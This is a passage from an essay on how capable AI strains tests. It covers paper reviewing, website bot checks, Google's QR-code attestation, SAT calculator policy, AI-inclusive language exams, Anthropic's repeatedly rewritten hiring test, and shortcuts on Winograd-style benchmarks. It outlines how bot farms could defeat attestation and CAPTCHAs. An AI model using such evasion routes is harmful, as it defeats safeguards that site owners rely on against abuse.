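Theoretical computer scientists face the same problem with research papers. Uriel Feige of the Weizmann Institute writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that AI is increasingly doing almost all the work on papers as good as those at the major conferences. STOC, one of those conferences, still judges papers, but each submission to its 2027 edition also needs a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that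 it added this requirement because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

The committee lets authors and reviewers use AI. It is sensible to treat papers differently from school essays in this way, because a proof is just as correct if a machine found it. But people also take a paper as evidence that its authors understand the result, and a machine's help weakens that evidence. The video is meant to show that the authors understand the result, without changing how reviewers judge the proof.

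A recorded video tests understanding less well than the live conversation that Corbin and colleagues recommend, because an author can read out a script that a model wrote and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step holds. But the committee has also limited each author to five submissions and made submissions public with the authors' names, so researchers who give a confused explanation will do so in front of colleagues who may later consider them for a job. These rules have not kept the number of submissions down. The public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, while the committee gives about 800 for the two previous editions.

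### Scoring visitors without a puzzle

Many website owners now set most visitors no task at all, which takes control of conditions further than any exam board has. With invisible risk scoring, software gathers evidence about a visit in the background and scores how likely the visit is to be abusive. The site's owner sets a threshold, and only visitors on the wrong side of it get a puzzle or another check. In Google's system, owners can also write rules based on the visitor's network address, the browser's description of itself or the verified identity of a known bot, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* (2026). Jian Zhen, a product manager at Google, promises "silent background verification" in place of puzzles for most users (InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA*).

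Suppose 9,000 people and 1,000 programs visit a site, and its scoring flags 5% of the people and 80% of the programs. The site gives the flagged visitors a puzzle that 85.2% of people and 5.9% of programs pass, which are the pass rates for non-specialists and GPT-5.2 on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs.

| | People turned away | Programs let in |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the puzzle | 1,332 | 59 |
| Only flagged visitors get it | 67 | 247 |

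With scoring, a site would admit nearly all the people that the puzzle alone would have rejected, but it would also admit four times as many programs, most of which would never see a puzzle. Many shops would accept this trade-off, though a site selling scarce concert tickets might not.

The scores have no fixed meaning because Google recalibrates them. When it did so for its iPhone software in May 2026, it advised developers to adjust their thresholds if they saw many false positives. According to heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles*, Google says account takeovers fall by 51% on average when owners combine evidence from a whole session. Account takeovers are a more useful measure than the number of puzzles solved, but they don't show how many genuine customers the system turned away.

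### Device attestation and Google's QR code

Programs can imitate a person's behaviour, so some companies look for evidence that is harder to fake. In device attestation, a phone or computer uses cryptography to prove what kind of device it is. In a typical design, the manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected chip and certifies the matching public key. To check a device, a service sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number together with a statement about the device's software, and the service checks the signature with the public key. A program without an approved chip can't produce the signature, and a copied signature won't work because each request has a different number.

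Google announced a check of this type in April 2026, when it made reCAPTCHA part of a wider product called Cloud Fraud Defense. It released a preview in July. If an order looks suspicious, the site shows a QR code that the customer has to scan with a smartphone. heise online reports that the aim is to make automated attacks uneconomic.

Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, makes the fullest case against the system. Kushnir sells a competing product, Private Captcha. He wrote two months before the preview, so his account of how attackers will beat the system is a prediction. He says users need a recent iPhone or iPad, or a recent Android device running Google Play Services, Google's own software layer. The title refers to Web Environment Integrity, a plan for browser attestation that Google dropped in 2023 after objections from Mozilla and others.

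His first objection is that a scan proves only that someone has an approved phone. The owner of a bot farm can point a phone's camera at a screen automatically, and a suitable phone costs about $30. His logic is plainly right, so Google has to rely on making the attack expensive. If one phone could pass a thousand checks, each would cost 3 cents, much less than the 40 cents or so it cost to solve one Next-Gen puzzle with Gemini 3 Flash. If Google accepted only ten scans a day from each phone, someone who wanted 100,000 fake accounts in a day would need 10,000 phones, costing $300,000, but a ticket tout who wanted 300 accounts would need only 30 phones, costing $900.

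But to enforce such a limit, Google has to recognise the phone when it comes back. Kushnir's second objection is that every successful scan tells Google which device visited which site. Scans still go through Google, although InfoQ reports that the company has changed its terms to make the sites, not Google, legally responsible for how visitors' data is used.

The third objection is that the check shuts people out. Kushnir lists GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android used by journalists and activists, among the systems that would fail, and notes that Firefox for Android is not on Google's list of supported browsers. People without smartphones would fail too. Google can reply that sites show the code only for suspicious activity and can choose other challenges. But if a site offers a puzzle to anyone who can't scan the code, programs can request the puzzle too, just as they can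 choose a CAPTCHA's audio version. Kushnir also quotes a security professional who doubts that office workers could tell a real code from a fraudulent one.

Kushnir's alternative is proof of work, in which the visitor's computer has to do a calculation before the site lets it in. One visitor hardly notices the calculation, but a bot farm has to repeat it for every attempt. Unless the site makes the calculations harder, the total work grows in proportion to the number of attempts, not exponentially as Kushnir says. Proof of work protects privacy better than attestation and excludes fewer devices. But it is even weaker evidence that a person is present, since any program can do the calculation.

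### A private credential, and a place for agents

In July 2026, Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, announced that it was working with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge on an open standard. The standard is meant to let visitors prove that their visit is not malicious without giving up their privacy (Luis A., 2026).

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to limit someone's use of a service without following them around, using David Chaum's blind signatures. In the version based on RSA encryption, the issuer has a public key (N, e) and a secret number d. A phone chooses a token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer

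m · rᵉ mod N

The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ · r. The phone divides by r and keeps mᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen. An issuer could give each approved phone ten tokens a day, and a site could check that a token was genuine and unused without learning which phone it came from. The browser makers may choose another method, but with this one Google could limit scans without tracking phones. It doesn't remove the third objection, because someone still has to decide which phones get tokens.

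Unlike a CAPTCHA, such a standard could let in a harmless program. Google has made a similar change. Its new system lets an AI agent prove its identity cryptographically, and a site owner can allow a verified agent to look up prices but apply stricter rules when it tries to pay. Sites that work this way still try to prevent abuse, but they no longer treat every machine as a threat.

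## Changing the ability under test to include work with AI

Some test designers want to allow AI help under conditions, much as those websites allow agents. They argue that the ability itself has changed. If students and office workers now write with a chatbot beside them, an exam that forbids chatbots measures how well they write alone, which they seldom do. The exam would then miss part of the ability it is meant to measure, even if every candidate were honest. *Generative AI as a Design Variable* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that examiners restrict AI if it would hide the skill they want to measure, allow limited help with side tasks, and require AI only if working with it is that skill.

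### Calculators in the SAT

Mathematics exams changed in a similar way long before chatbots. In 1990 the College Board's trustees voted to allow calculators in the SAT for the first time, starting in spring 1994. Doubts about calculators had helped delay the vote, according to Pitsch (1990) in *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring ’94 Test*.

Early experiments with calculators found smaller effects than one might expect. For *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations* (1991), Morgan and Stevens gave nearly 7,000 students 40 questions that didn't require a calculator, and let about half of them use one. Calculators substantially improved results on only three questions. For *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning* (1995), Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell let a random half of their sample use calculators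 on 70 SAT questions. Boys and girls gained about equally, but students who routinely used calculators in class tests had an advantage. A calculator could make a question a better or worse measure of mathematical reasoning.

The effect of allowing a calculator depends on what a question is meant to test. A student who works out 3/8 of 41.6 by hand shows some skill with fractions and decimals, while a student with a calculator shows only that they can type in the calculation. If the question is how much paint a house needs, a calculator prevents arithmetic slips, but the student still has to work out what to multiply. In *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, Dorans and Lawrence (1994) identified SAT questions that measured quite different skills when students used a calculator and so no longer belonged in a test that allowed one.

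In 2016 the College Board partly reversed its decision to allow calculators. Students had to do 25 of the 80 minutes of mathematics without one, according to its *SAT Suite of Assessments Teacher Implementation Guide*. David Coleman, the College Board's president, said this part would assess fluency and number sense. In *The New SAT* (Loewus, 2014), W. Gary Martin, a professor of mathematics education, said he knew of no workplace that would forbid a useful tool. Linda Gojak, who led the national association of mathematics teachers, accepted the change because she had seen students reach for calculators for sums they could have done in their heads.

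The digital SAT, which replaced the paper test in the United States in 2024, allows calculators throughout the math section. The paper test had a no-calculator part, which the College Board had introduced to assure universities that high scorers could do arithmetic unaided. The College Board's *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* (2022) explains that a single rule is easier to administer and that the ban did not fit how students work. It also cites a review of 52 studies, most of which found that learning with calculators had no effect on students' procedural skill. But even if calculators don't harm the average student's arithmetic, universities still can't tell from SAT scores which applicants are good at it.

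The new test is closer to how people use mathematics, and students who reason well lose fewer marks to slips. But students no longer have to calculate for themselves to pass any part of it.

The College Board still limits which calculators students can use on the SAT. Its *SAT Calculator Policy* gives everyone the same built-in graphing calculator and lets them bring their own, but bans models that can factor expressions or solve equations symbolically. The College Board allows those models in its Advanced Placement exams, where it says they don't cause the same problem. This precedent supports allowing a tool once exam designers have decided which skills it may take over. That decision is harder for a chatbot, which can take over far more of the work.

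### Xi's wider definition of communicative competence

In the 1990s and 2000s, language testers worried that technology would distort their scores, so researchers checked whether familiarity with computers affected TOEFL and IELTS results. Xi (2025), in *Revisiting communicative competence in the age of AI*, instead proposes making the use of technology part of the ability being tested. Communicative competence, the ability to use language for real purposes, would include prompting AI tools and judging and revising their output. Xi argues that university students already have tools that can polish or draft their papers, so a test of conventional skills alone won't select the applicants most likely to cope at university.

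In one of Xi's sample tasks, the candidate writes and submits a text unaided, gets AI feedback on its language, content and suitability for the audience, and then submits a revision. The examiner can see both what the candidate wrote alone and how they used the feedback. In another task, an AI writes a letter to a school principal against compulsory uniforms and an article on the same subject for the school newspaper. The candidate compares the two and adapts the writing for a third audience. This task tests judgement of style but gives the examiner no unaided draft for comparison.

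Xi would vary the tools according to the candidates' level and what depends on the result.

| Candidates | Low-stakes test | High-stakes test |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Editing tools | No tools |
| Intermediate | Editing and generative tools | Editing tools |
| Advanced | Editing and generative tools | Editing and generative tools |

Tests for beginners focus on grammar and punctuation, which a generative AI tool would supply. Weaker learners may also struggle to use its sophisticated prose.

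Xi expects high-stakes tests to change slowly. Candidates with little access to AI would have had less practice using it, so their scores would partly reflect that lack of access. Publishers would have to pay for custom tools and years of research while competing to make their tests convenient. In 2025, according to Xi, no large-scale language test let candidates use even a grammar checker, and TOEFL's later redesign did not add AI help. Xi therefore recommends starting with low-stakes classroom tests, then moving to local exams whose candidates have similar access to technology.

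### Construct drift

In *When the Target Domain Changes*, Gui (2026) uses the term "AI-mediated construct drift" for cases where AI changes the abilities people need in real settings, but the tests for those settings still assume unaided work. The result is a kind of construct underrepresentation that develops over time rather than coming from a mistake in the original design.

A publisher's usual checks may not reveal this drift. If students now draft their coursework with AI, an essay exam may predict that coursework less well even though it ranks unaided writers as reliably as it did ten years ago, its raters still agree, and its scores still correlate with those of other unaided tests. Researchers would have to study how students now write to detect the change. Gui has no new data and calls drift a hypothesis. Low correlations with university grades would not confirm it, because the relationship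 between English scores and grades already varied by test and discipline.

Gui makes a more modest claim than Xi. Students still need unaided English, for example to notice when an AI's summary is wrong or its revision has changed their meaning. But universities should not treat a score for unaided English as full evidence that someone is ready to study where AI is commonly used. Publishers could immediately label the score "unaided academic English proficiency", which is more accurate and costs almost nothing.

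### One assistant for everyone

To measure work with AI as well, Gui proposes what he or she calls bounded AI mediation, in which examiners standardise the help:

1. Every candidate gets the same assistant, with the same model version, interface, hidden instructions and time limit.
2. The examiners decide in advance what it may do. It might explain vocabulary or point out incoherent passages, but refuse to write a thesis statement or a finished paragraph.
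3. The system logs every request and reply, so that researchers can see how candidates used the help.
4. The task requires something the assistant does not supply, such as reasons for accepting or rejecting its suggestions.
5. Markers assess the finished text separately from the process that produced it.

In Gui's example, candidates read two academic texts, one of which comes with an AI summary containing two factual errors. They have to find and correct the errors, then write a short argument that uses both texts. An AI assistant can summarise individual paragraphs and flag problems in a draft, but it can't write the argument.

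These limits let examiners attribute the argument to the candidate, but they make the task less realistic, since a student outside the exam can ask a chatbot for the whole essay. The score would measure how well someone works with a restricted assistant. Gui acknowledges that nobody has yet validated this approach.

Gui also raises a problem of fairness. Universities usually require English tests only from applicants who aren't native speakers. If the tests began to cover prompting and checking sources, these applicants would have to prove skills that native speakers need just as much but don't have to prove. This is a good reason to keep general AI skills out of English tests, or to test everyone on them.

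### Assessing a moving target

If examiners fix the model version, the assistant goes out of date, which can quickly affect a test. In June 2024, Arieli-Attali, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues asked ten ninth-grade students in Israel to plan a class trip with ChatGPT and check its answers (*Assessing AI skills*, 2025). Chatbots writing in Hebrew still invented restaurants and suggested stops for breakfast and lunch that were more than eight hours' drive apart, so the students had many errors to find. Less than a year later, the answers were almost entirely accurate, and the task no longer made students deal with false information.

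Designers can plant errors for candidates to find, as Gui does. But a candidate who spots an invented restaurant won't necessarily spot the subtler mistakes a better model makes. Arieli-Attali and colleagues suggest testing skills that change more slowly, such as critical thinking, and revising the tasks often.

Their first study also supports Gui's case for logging. One student researched her trip thoroughly and checked most of the details, but her brochure was a plain paragraph with a few errors. It would have earned a low score and hidden most of her good work. Gao and colleagues found that they could score physics students' use of AI from the records the students left, so examiners don't have to rely on the finished product alone.

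Arieli-Attali and colleagues also recommend testing a broad skill such as creativity both with and without AI, because teachers may neglect whichever form the test omits. Their second study shows that putting both forms in one task isn't enough. They asked 72 students to plan an activity, have ChatGPT improve the plan, and compare the two versions. Only 21% made a thoughtful comparison, while 45% said they didn't know or left the question blank. The students had little at stake, so candidates in a real exam might try harder.

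### Scores with and without AI

An unaided exam may not identify the people who do best with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes research by Riedl and Weidmann that estimated people's ability alone and with AI. A statistical model that treated these as separate abilities predicted the results better than one that treated them as a single ability, by about five times the standard error of the difference. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or think, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone.

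This supports Xi's view that working with AI is partly a separate skill. But that skill could still correlate closely with unaided ability. If the correlation were 0.9, an unaided exam would rank most people much as an aided one would.

A shared assistant may also make candidates harder to tell apart. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between candidates:

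reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose an unaided test has a true-score variance of 9 and an error variance of 1, so its reliability is 0.90. If using an AI assistant halves the standard deviation of true scores, their variance falls to 2.25. With the same error variance, reliability drops to 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69, and chance has much more influence on who gets the last university place.

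Some indirect evidence supports this concern. In Morgan and Stevens's experiment, the questions that didn't need a calculator gave more reliable scores when students had none. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating review of experiments, found that AI improved people's results by a wide margin when AI alone did better than the people alone, but not when the people did better. Weaker candidates might therefore gain most from an assistant, though the review compares experiments, not candidates in one exam. Open-ended tasks may have the opposite effect. The trip brochures varied so much that Arieli-Attali and colleagues thought it would be extremely hard to write a common marking guide.

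Scores are also hard to interpret when the assistant is better at the task than the candidate. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. When the AI alone outperformed the people, human involvement often made the result worse. A candidate in that position could do best by submitting the assistant's answer unchanged, and a high score would show only that they had not changed it. Examiners should therefore publish the assistant's own score on the task, so that a university can see what the candidate added. Employers that allow AI in hiring tests need the same figure.

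Designers can also record what people do before they get help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a quiz agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from AI systems and then gave a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows what each team changed, but some teams might have corrected themselves if given a second chance to think without the suggestions. A control group given only that second chance would separate the two effects.

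None of these experiments settles whether exams should include AI. To do that, researchers would have to give the same candidates comparable exam tasks with and without it, then see which scores better predicted their later work. Gui lists the comparison with and without AI, but not the follow-up, as future research.

The researchers would also need to test people with a second assistant, because none of this work shows that skill with one carries over to another. The calculator evidence gives some reason for doubt, since students who were used to calculators had an advantage, and the College Board still advises candidates to bring a familiar model. If the skill doesn't carry over, scores will lose their value whenever a new assistant is introduced. Publishers would also find it hard to link old scores to new ones. Dorans and Lawrence found that the shared questions used to link two tests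 work only if candidates answer them under the same calculator conditions, and a change of assistant would probably cause the same problem.

### What people can do alone

Martin's argument about calculators is most convincing for work in which people always have the tool and can check its results. Universities and many employers also need to know what applicants can do without the tool. Suppose two applicants both score 8 out of 10 with an assistant, but without it one scores 8 and the other 4. The aided score alone would not show this difference. They might write equally good coursework, but the one who scored 4 alone is likely to struggle in a seminar and to miss errors in what the assistant writes.

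Some decisions depend on how well a person works without AI. An interpreter who has to work when the network is down needs to be tested without AI, however often they use it on other days.

Gui proposes keeping a measure of unaided English and developing a separate one for work with AI. Universities would learn more from two scores than from one, and could keep using the first if the second became outdated. But two tests take longer and cost more, and publishers have recently been shortening their exams. The College Board tried having both aided and unaided sections in mathematics but dropped the unaided one after eight years, partly because a single rule was easier to administer.

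## A hiring test rewritten each time a model beat it

Anthropic lets applicants for performance engineering jobs use AI on a take-home test, so it has had to decide what to conclude from a good score when an AI could have earned it alone. These engineers make programs run faster on the chips that train AI models. Tristan Hume, a lead on the company's performance team, designed the test and described its history in January 2026 in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. He considered versions of all four responses to a machine passing a test, and explained why he rejected some.

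The test allowed candidates to use AI, which was an exception to company policy. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells candidates to complete take-home tests without AI unless the company says otherwise. Hume allowed it because engineers use AI at work and he expected a problem lasting several hours to leave candidates plenty to do themselves.

### The first version

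In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and had too few performance engineers. Hume advertised on Twitter and got more promising applicants than his colleagues had time to interview, so he spent two weeks building a four-hour test. He wanted it to resemble the job, give candidates many chances to show their skill, require no specialist knowledge and be fun.

Candidates had to speed up a slow program for an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated in software. The program sends a batch of numbers down a branching tree. At each fork it combines a number with a value stored there, scrambles the result, and goes left or right depending on whether the scrambled number is odd or even. The score is the number of clock cycles the chip needs, so lower is better.

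The slow program performs one operation at a time, but the chip can perform several in each cycle and apply one operation to several numbers at once. After a warm-up, candidates chose which of these features to use first. They also had to find a bug, which tested whether they could build their own debugging tools. Hume left deep learning out of the problem because most performance engineers had not worked on it and could learn it on the job.

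About 1,000 candidates took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team. One early applicant scored far above the rest and, soon after joining, found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs. These results are encouraging, but Hume has no comparable information about the people Anthropic rejected, some of whom might have done just as well.

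### Two defeats

By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost everyone's four-hour result.

The problem had far more depth than anyone could explore in four hours, so Hume looked for the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the start of version two. According to the notes Anthropic (2026) published with the code, candidates now began with a program that took 18,532 cycles, about eight times as fast as the starting program in the public release. Hume also added features to the chip, and cut the time limit to two hours because finding four free hours had been delaying applications by weeks.

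Version two rewarded clever ideas more and debugging less. Removing work that AI can do makes sense if the employer wants to know what a person adds, but debugging was becoming a larger part of the job. Hume writes that performance engineers at Anthropic now do a lot of difficult debugging, along with designing systems and checking that they work correctly.

Version two lasted several months. When Hume gave it to an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5, the model reached the pass mark in under an hour. Then it stopped, having concluded, as most people do, that the chip could not fetch data from memory any faster.

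The public release of the test shows why. The program sends 256 numbers through 16 steps each, which requires 4,096 lookups in the tree, and the chip can do two lookups per cycle:

4,096 / 2 = 2,048 cycles

This limit can be lowered because all the numbers start at the top of the tree, where there are few values to look up. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*, a walkthrough of one solution, explains how to load the 15 values in the top four levels once and reuse them. The numbers return to the top after 11 steps, so they spend 8 of their 16 steps in those levels. Reusing the values therefore removes half the lookups and lowers the limit to roughly 1,024 cycles.

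Hume told Claude what cycle count was possible, and Claude found a trick to get around the bottleneck. After two hours, Claude had matched the best score a person had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, gives a slightly different account. It says the model beat every human candidate within two hours, but a footnote adds that this result came from selecting among several attempts. In Claude Code, according to the footnote, the model matched the best candidate only without a time limit, whereas Hume says it did so in two hours, after a hint. Either way, the model had already reached the pass mark without a hint, so a candidate could pass by delegating the whole test to it.

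### The options Hume rejected

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and that people who were still useful at work should be able to show it with AI available. The first reason is more convincing. Candidates can ignore a ban on AI in a take-home test, just as students can ignore the university rules that Corbin and colleagues criticised. Supervision would make the ban enforceable, but Hume had chosen a take-home test partly so that candidates could work unobserved in their own editor.

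Others suggested raising the pass mark so that candidates had to do substantially better than Claude Code alone. Hume objected that Claude works too fast for this. People typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so anyone steering Claude would always be catching up, and the best strategy might be to sit back and watch. He may be right, though he doesn't report trying it. His own session with Opus 4.5 suggests that a candidate could instead wait until the model gives up and then push it further. But Hume knew that a better score was possible, and a candidate would have had to work that out.

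Hume tried a harder problem based on one of his trickier jobs at Anthropic. The task was to turn the rows of a table into columns without bank conflicts, the delays that occur when several requests need the same section of memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole calculation, which Hume had not thought of and which would not have worked in the original job. He changed the problem to rule this out, and the model failed to find the best solution until he gave it more time to think.

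Hume concluded that he had chosen a poor problem, because engineers working on many kinds of chip had struggled with it and Claude had learned from their work. Other realistic problems are likely to have this weakness, since engineers tend to write about the difficulties they meet most often.

### Puzzles for a tiny machine

For the final version, Hume stopped trying to make the test resemble the job and borrowed from Zachtronics games, a series of programming puzzles. In *Shenzhen I/O*, for instance, the player writes programs for chips that hold about ten instructions each and can store only one or two numbers. Players therefore need unusual tricks, such as using a program's current position to remember something. For example, a program that has to track whether it has received an odd or even number of signals can have two identical waiting loops and switch between them at each signal.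 It doesn't need to store a number, because the loop it is in shows whether the count is odd or even.

Hume's puzzles use a similarly small instruction set, and candidates try to solve each one in as few instructions as possible. He tested one medium-hard puzzle on Opus 4.5, which failed. He then wrote more puzzles and had colleagues check that people who knew them less well than he did could still outperform the model. The test supplies no debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether to add a few print statements or ask an AI to build a debugger.

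Of Hume's four goals, resemblance to the job suffered most. He writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have", and that the new test works because it simulates novel work. But only part of a performance engineer's work is novel. A candidate could be excellent at fitting logic into ten instructions but poor at finding out why a large system gives wrong answers.

The new test better met the goal of giving candidates many chances. Hume thinks its scores may depend less on luck because it has more independent parts. ETS makes the same argument for using many short tasks. But Hume regrets losing the varied depth of the original, in which strong candidates could keep improving a single program.

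The puzzles also require no knowledge of real chips, which fits the third goal. But people who have played a lot of Zachtronics games will have an advantage, and a performance engineer doesn't need that experience. Many candidates enjoyed the first version so much that they worked past the time limit, but Hume doesn't report how candidates reacted to the new one.

The evidence that the new test works is thin. Hume says scores "correlate well with the caliber of candidates' past work", but he gives no coefficient or number of candidates and doesn't say who judged the past work. If the judges knew the scores, that could have influenced their ratings. He also mentions that one of his most capable colleagues outscored every candidate so far, but that is only one person's result.

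Even a high correlation between scores and past work would not cover strong engineers without impressive records, because they have little past work to check their scores against. The first test was most useful for finding these engineers, since Anthropic could have found people with impressive records by reading their CVs. The evidence for the first test was better in this respect, because Hume had seen what people did after Anthropic hired them.

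### What the time limit measured

When Hume published his account, models could beat people under a time limit, but people still won if they had unlimited time. The best human solution was far better than anything Claude had produced, even when Claude had many hours. The two-hour score partly measured how quickly someone could understand an unfamiliar program, which a model can read in moments. Anthropic's launch announcement accurately described the test as one of ability and judgement "under time pressure".

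Cutting the test from four hours to two probably hurt human candidates more than the models. A candidate who needs an hour to understand the problem has three hours to improve the program in the longer test and one in the shorter, a loss of two-thirds, while a model that starts almost immediately loses only half. Hume shortened the test to speed up hiring, but he had chosen a long one partly because long problems are harder for AI to solve completely.

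A test lasting several days might have restored people's lead for a while, but it would have lost applicants with jobs or children. Hume notes that most real tasks take longer than his test. An engineer who needs three hours to find an excellent solution may therefore be a better hire than one who finds a fairly good solution in two, but would rank lower on the test.

### Later models

Anthropic released the original problem as a public challenge with no time limit, and later models have beaten every score it published for Claude.

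| Solver | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in the two-hour test | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best run | Many hours | 1,363 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 2 hours | 1,523 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, four agents | Until progress stopped | 1,103 |
| A person with some AI help | No limit | 1,158 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

*Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* describes the March 2026 experiment that produced the GPT-5.4 result. Its author wrote roughly five short sentences during the whole process, some just telling the model to keep going. When allowed to continue, GPT-5.4 reached 1,347 cycles, and Claude Opus 4.6 then improved GPT-5.4's program to 1,280.

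In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four copies of Opus 4.6 worked on the problem without internet access, sharing notes and code. They got down to 1,103 cycles after 596 attempts, while a single copy using the same system stopped at 1,350. With OpenEvolve, a more rigid search program, the same model got no lower than 2,740. As with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the software around a model can make more difference than a new model.

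Paradigm, the investment firm that now hosts the public leaderboard, reports the record for Fable 5 in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. It warns that its reference scores for models come from single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. People had been publishing solutions for months by then, so the model may have learned some of the tricks from them.

Anthropic has said only that the best human solution was substantially better than its own models' scores, so it's unclear whether 999 cycles beats it. The person who reached 1,158 cycles ranked 32nd on the leaderboard at the time, so that score was far from the best. But Fable needed only four hours, the original time limit, so the advantage people have with unlimited time is much smaller than it was in January, if it still exists.

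Anthropic has not published later models' scores on the final version, but research on other unusual programming languages gives reason to doubt that it is still hard for them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, 2026) tested leading models on 80 programming problems in languages almost nobody uses, one of which has only eight symbols. The best models solved all the problems in Python or JavaScript, but models solved only 0% to 11% in the unusual languages. This fits Hume's idea that unfamiliar instructions put models at a disadvantage.

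Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) described how agents handle four of those languages. In metaprogramming, an agent writes a program that produces another program, so it can do most of its reasoning in a familiar language.

Hume's puzzles are harder in one way, because a correct solution also has to be short. But a small instruction set leaves fewer short programs to search. If a puzzle allowed 20 choices for each instruction, a five-instruction program could be written in 3.2 million ways (20⁵), and an agent could write software to try them all. Ten instructions would allow about 10 trillion programs, so the agent would need a more efficient search. Hume tested the puzzles against Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

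### Giving up coding interviews

Another hiring manager at Anthropic has stopped trying to keep ahead of the models. Rieseberg (2026) announced in October, in *Hunger beats tenure*, that his teams would no longer give candidates coding interviews. He writes that these interviews were once a weak but useful predictor of success, but that the people who now achieve the most do so regardless of how well they perform in them.

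That observation may be right, but it has the same gap as the evidence for Hume's first version. If most of the people Rieseberg has worked with had to pass a coding interview to get their jobs, they would differ less in coding skill than applicants do. The interviews might still have kept out people who would have struggled.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. A coding test would therefore measure less of what these managers are looking for, even if no model could pass it.

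Judgement is harder to test, however. Hume found that much of what performance engineers now do is hard to assess objectively without a lot of time or shared background. An employer that drops its tests will probably rely more on past work and recommendations, which favours people who already have them. The first take-home test had given some graduates a way to get a job. Rieseberg is optimistic about junior engineers and advises them to build ambitious prototypes for their companies, but most of that advice is for people who are already employed.

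## Whether a machine's pass shows that the test failed

Hume replaced his hiring test because candidates could hand it to Claude, not because he doubted that Claude could speed up programs. An employer or exam board mainly needs to know who did the work. When a model passes a benchmark, people disagree about what the pass means. Some conclude that the model passed without using the ability the test was meant to measure, so the test needs repair. Others conclude that the model has the ability, and that changing the test now unfairly raises the standard.

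A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It may use clues in the wording or recall questions from its training data, or its developers may have tuned it to that test. Researchers can check for each of these, though the results are seldom clear-cut.

### Clues in the wording

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense in which the test-taker must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Readers get this right without noticing the ambiguity, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example.

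*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the test's designers tried to exclude shortcuts. They rejected a pair of sentences in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They also rejected one in which a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a clue in the shared words would point to the right answer only half the time.

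In a 2016 competition, the best of six systems scored 58% on similar pronoun questions. By November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences.

Some shortcuts had survived. Researchers found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which people say of roofs much more often than of trees. But a program that solved all 37 in this way and guessed the other 236 would score only

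(37 + 118) / 273 ≈ 57%

Simple associations therefore explain little of the 90%. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed stricter scoring, which gives credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right. A program that always chooses the same noun scores 50% on single sentences but zero on pairs. They concluded that most of the progress came from training models on sentences of this type.

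Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) built *WinoGrande*, a much larger set of about 44,000 problems, and used an algorithm to remove clues that machines could exploit. Their best model scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people, although the same work had produced the 90.1% score on the original sentences. This suggests that clues had inflated the older score. However, Kocijan and colleagues consider many of the new sentences flawed, and a model with common sense can still get a flawed sentence wrong.

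A more direct check is to reword the questions without changing their content. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote a commonly used part of WinoGrande so that the blank came at the end of each sentence. The score of Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, fell from 78% to 70%, and every other model they tested also did worse. Memorisation can't fully explain the drop, because some of these models were trained on text that contained none of the original sentences.

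But the rewording also changed the scoring. Gevers and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to the words after the blank in the original sentences, but to the answer itself in the new ones. They think this could explain the drop. They also tested only models from 2022 to 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Questions the model has already seen

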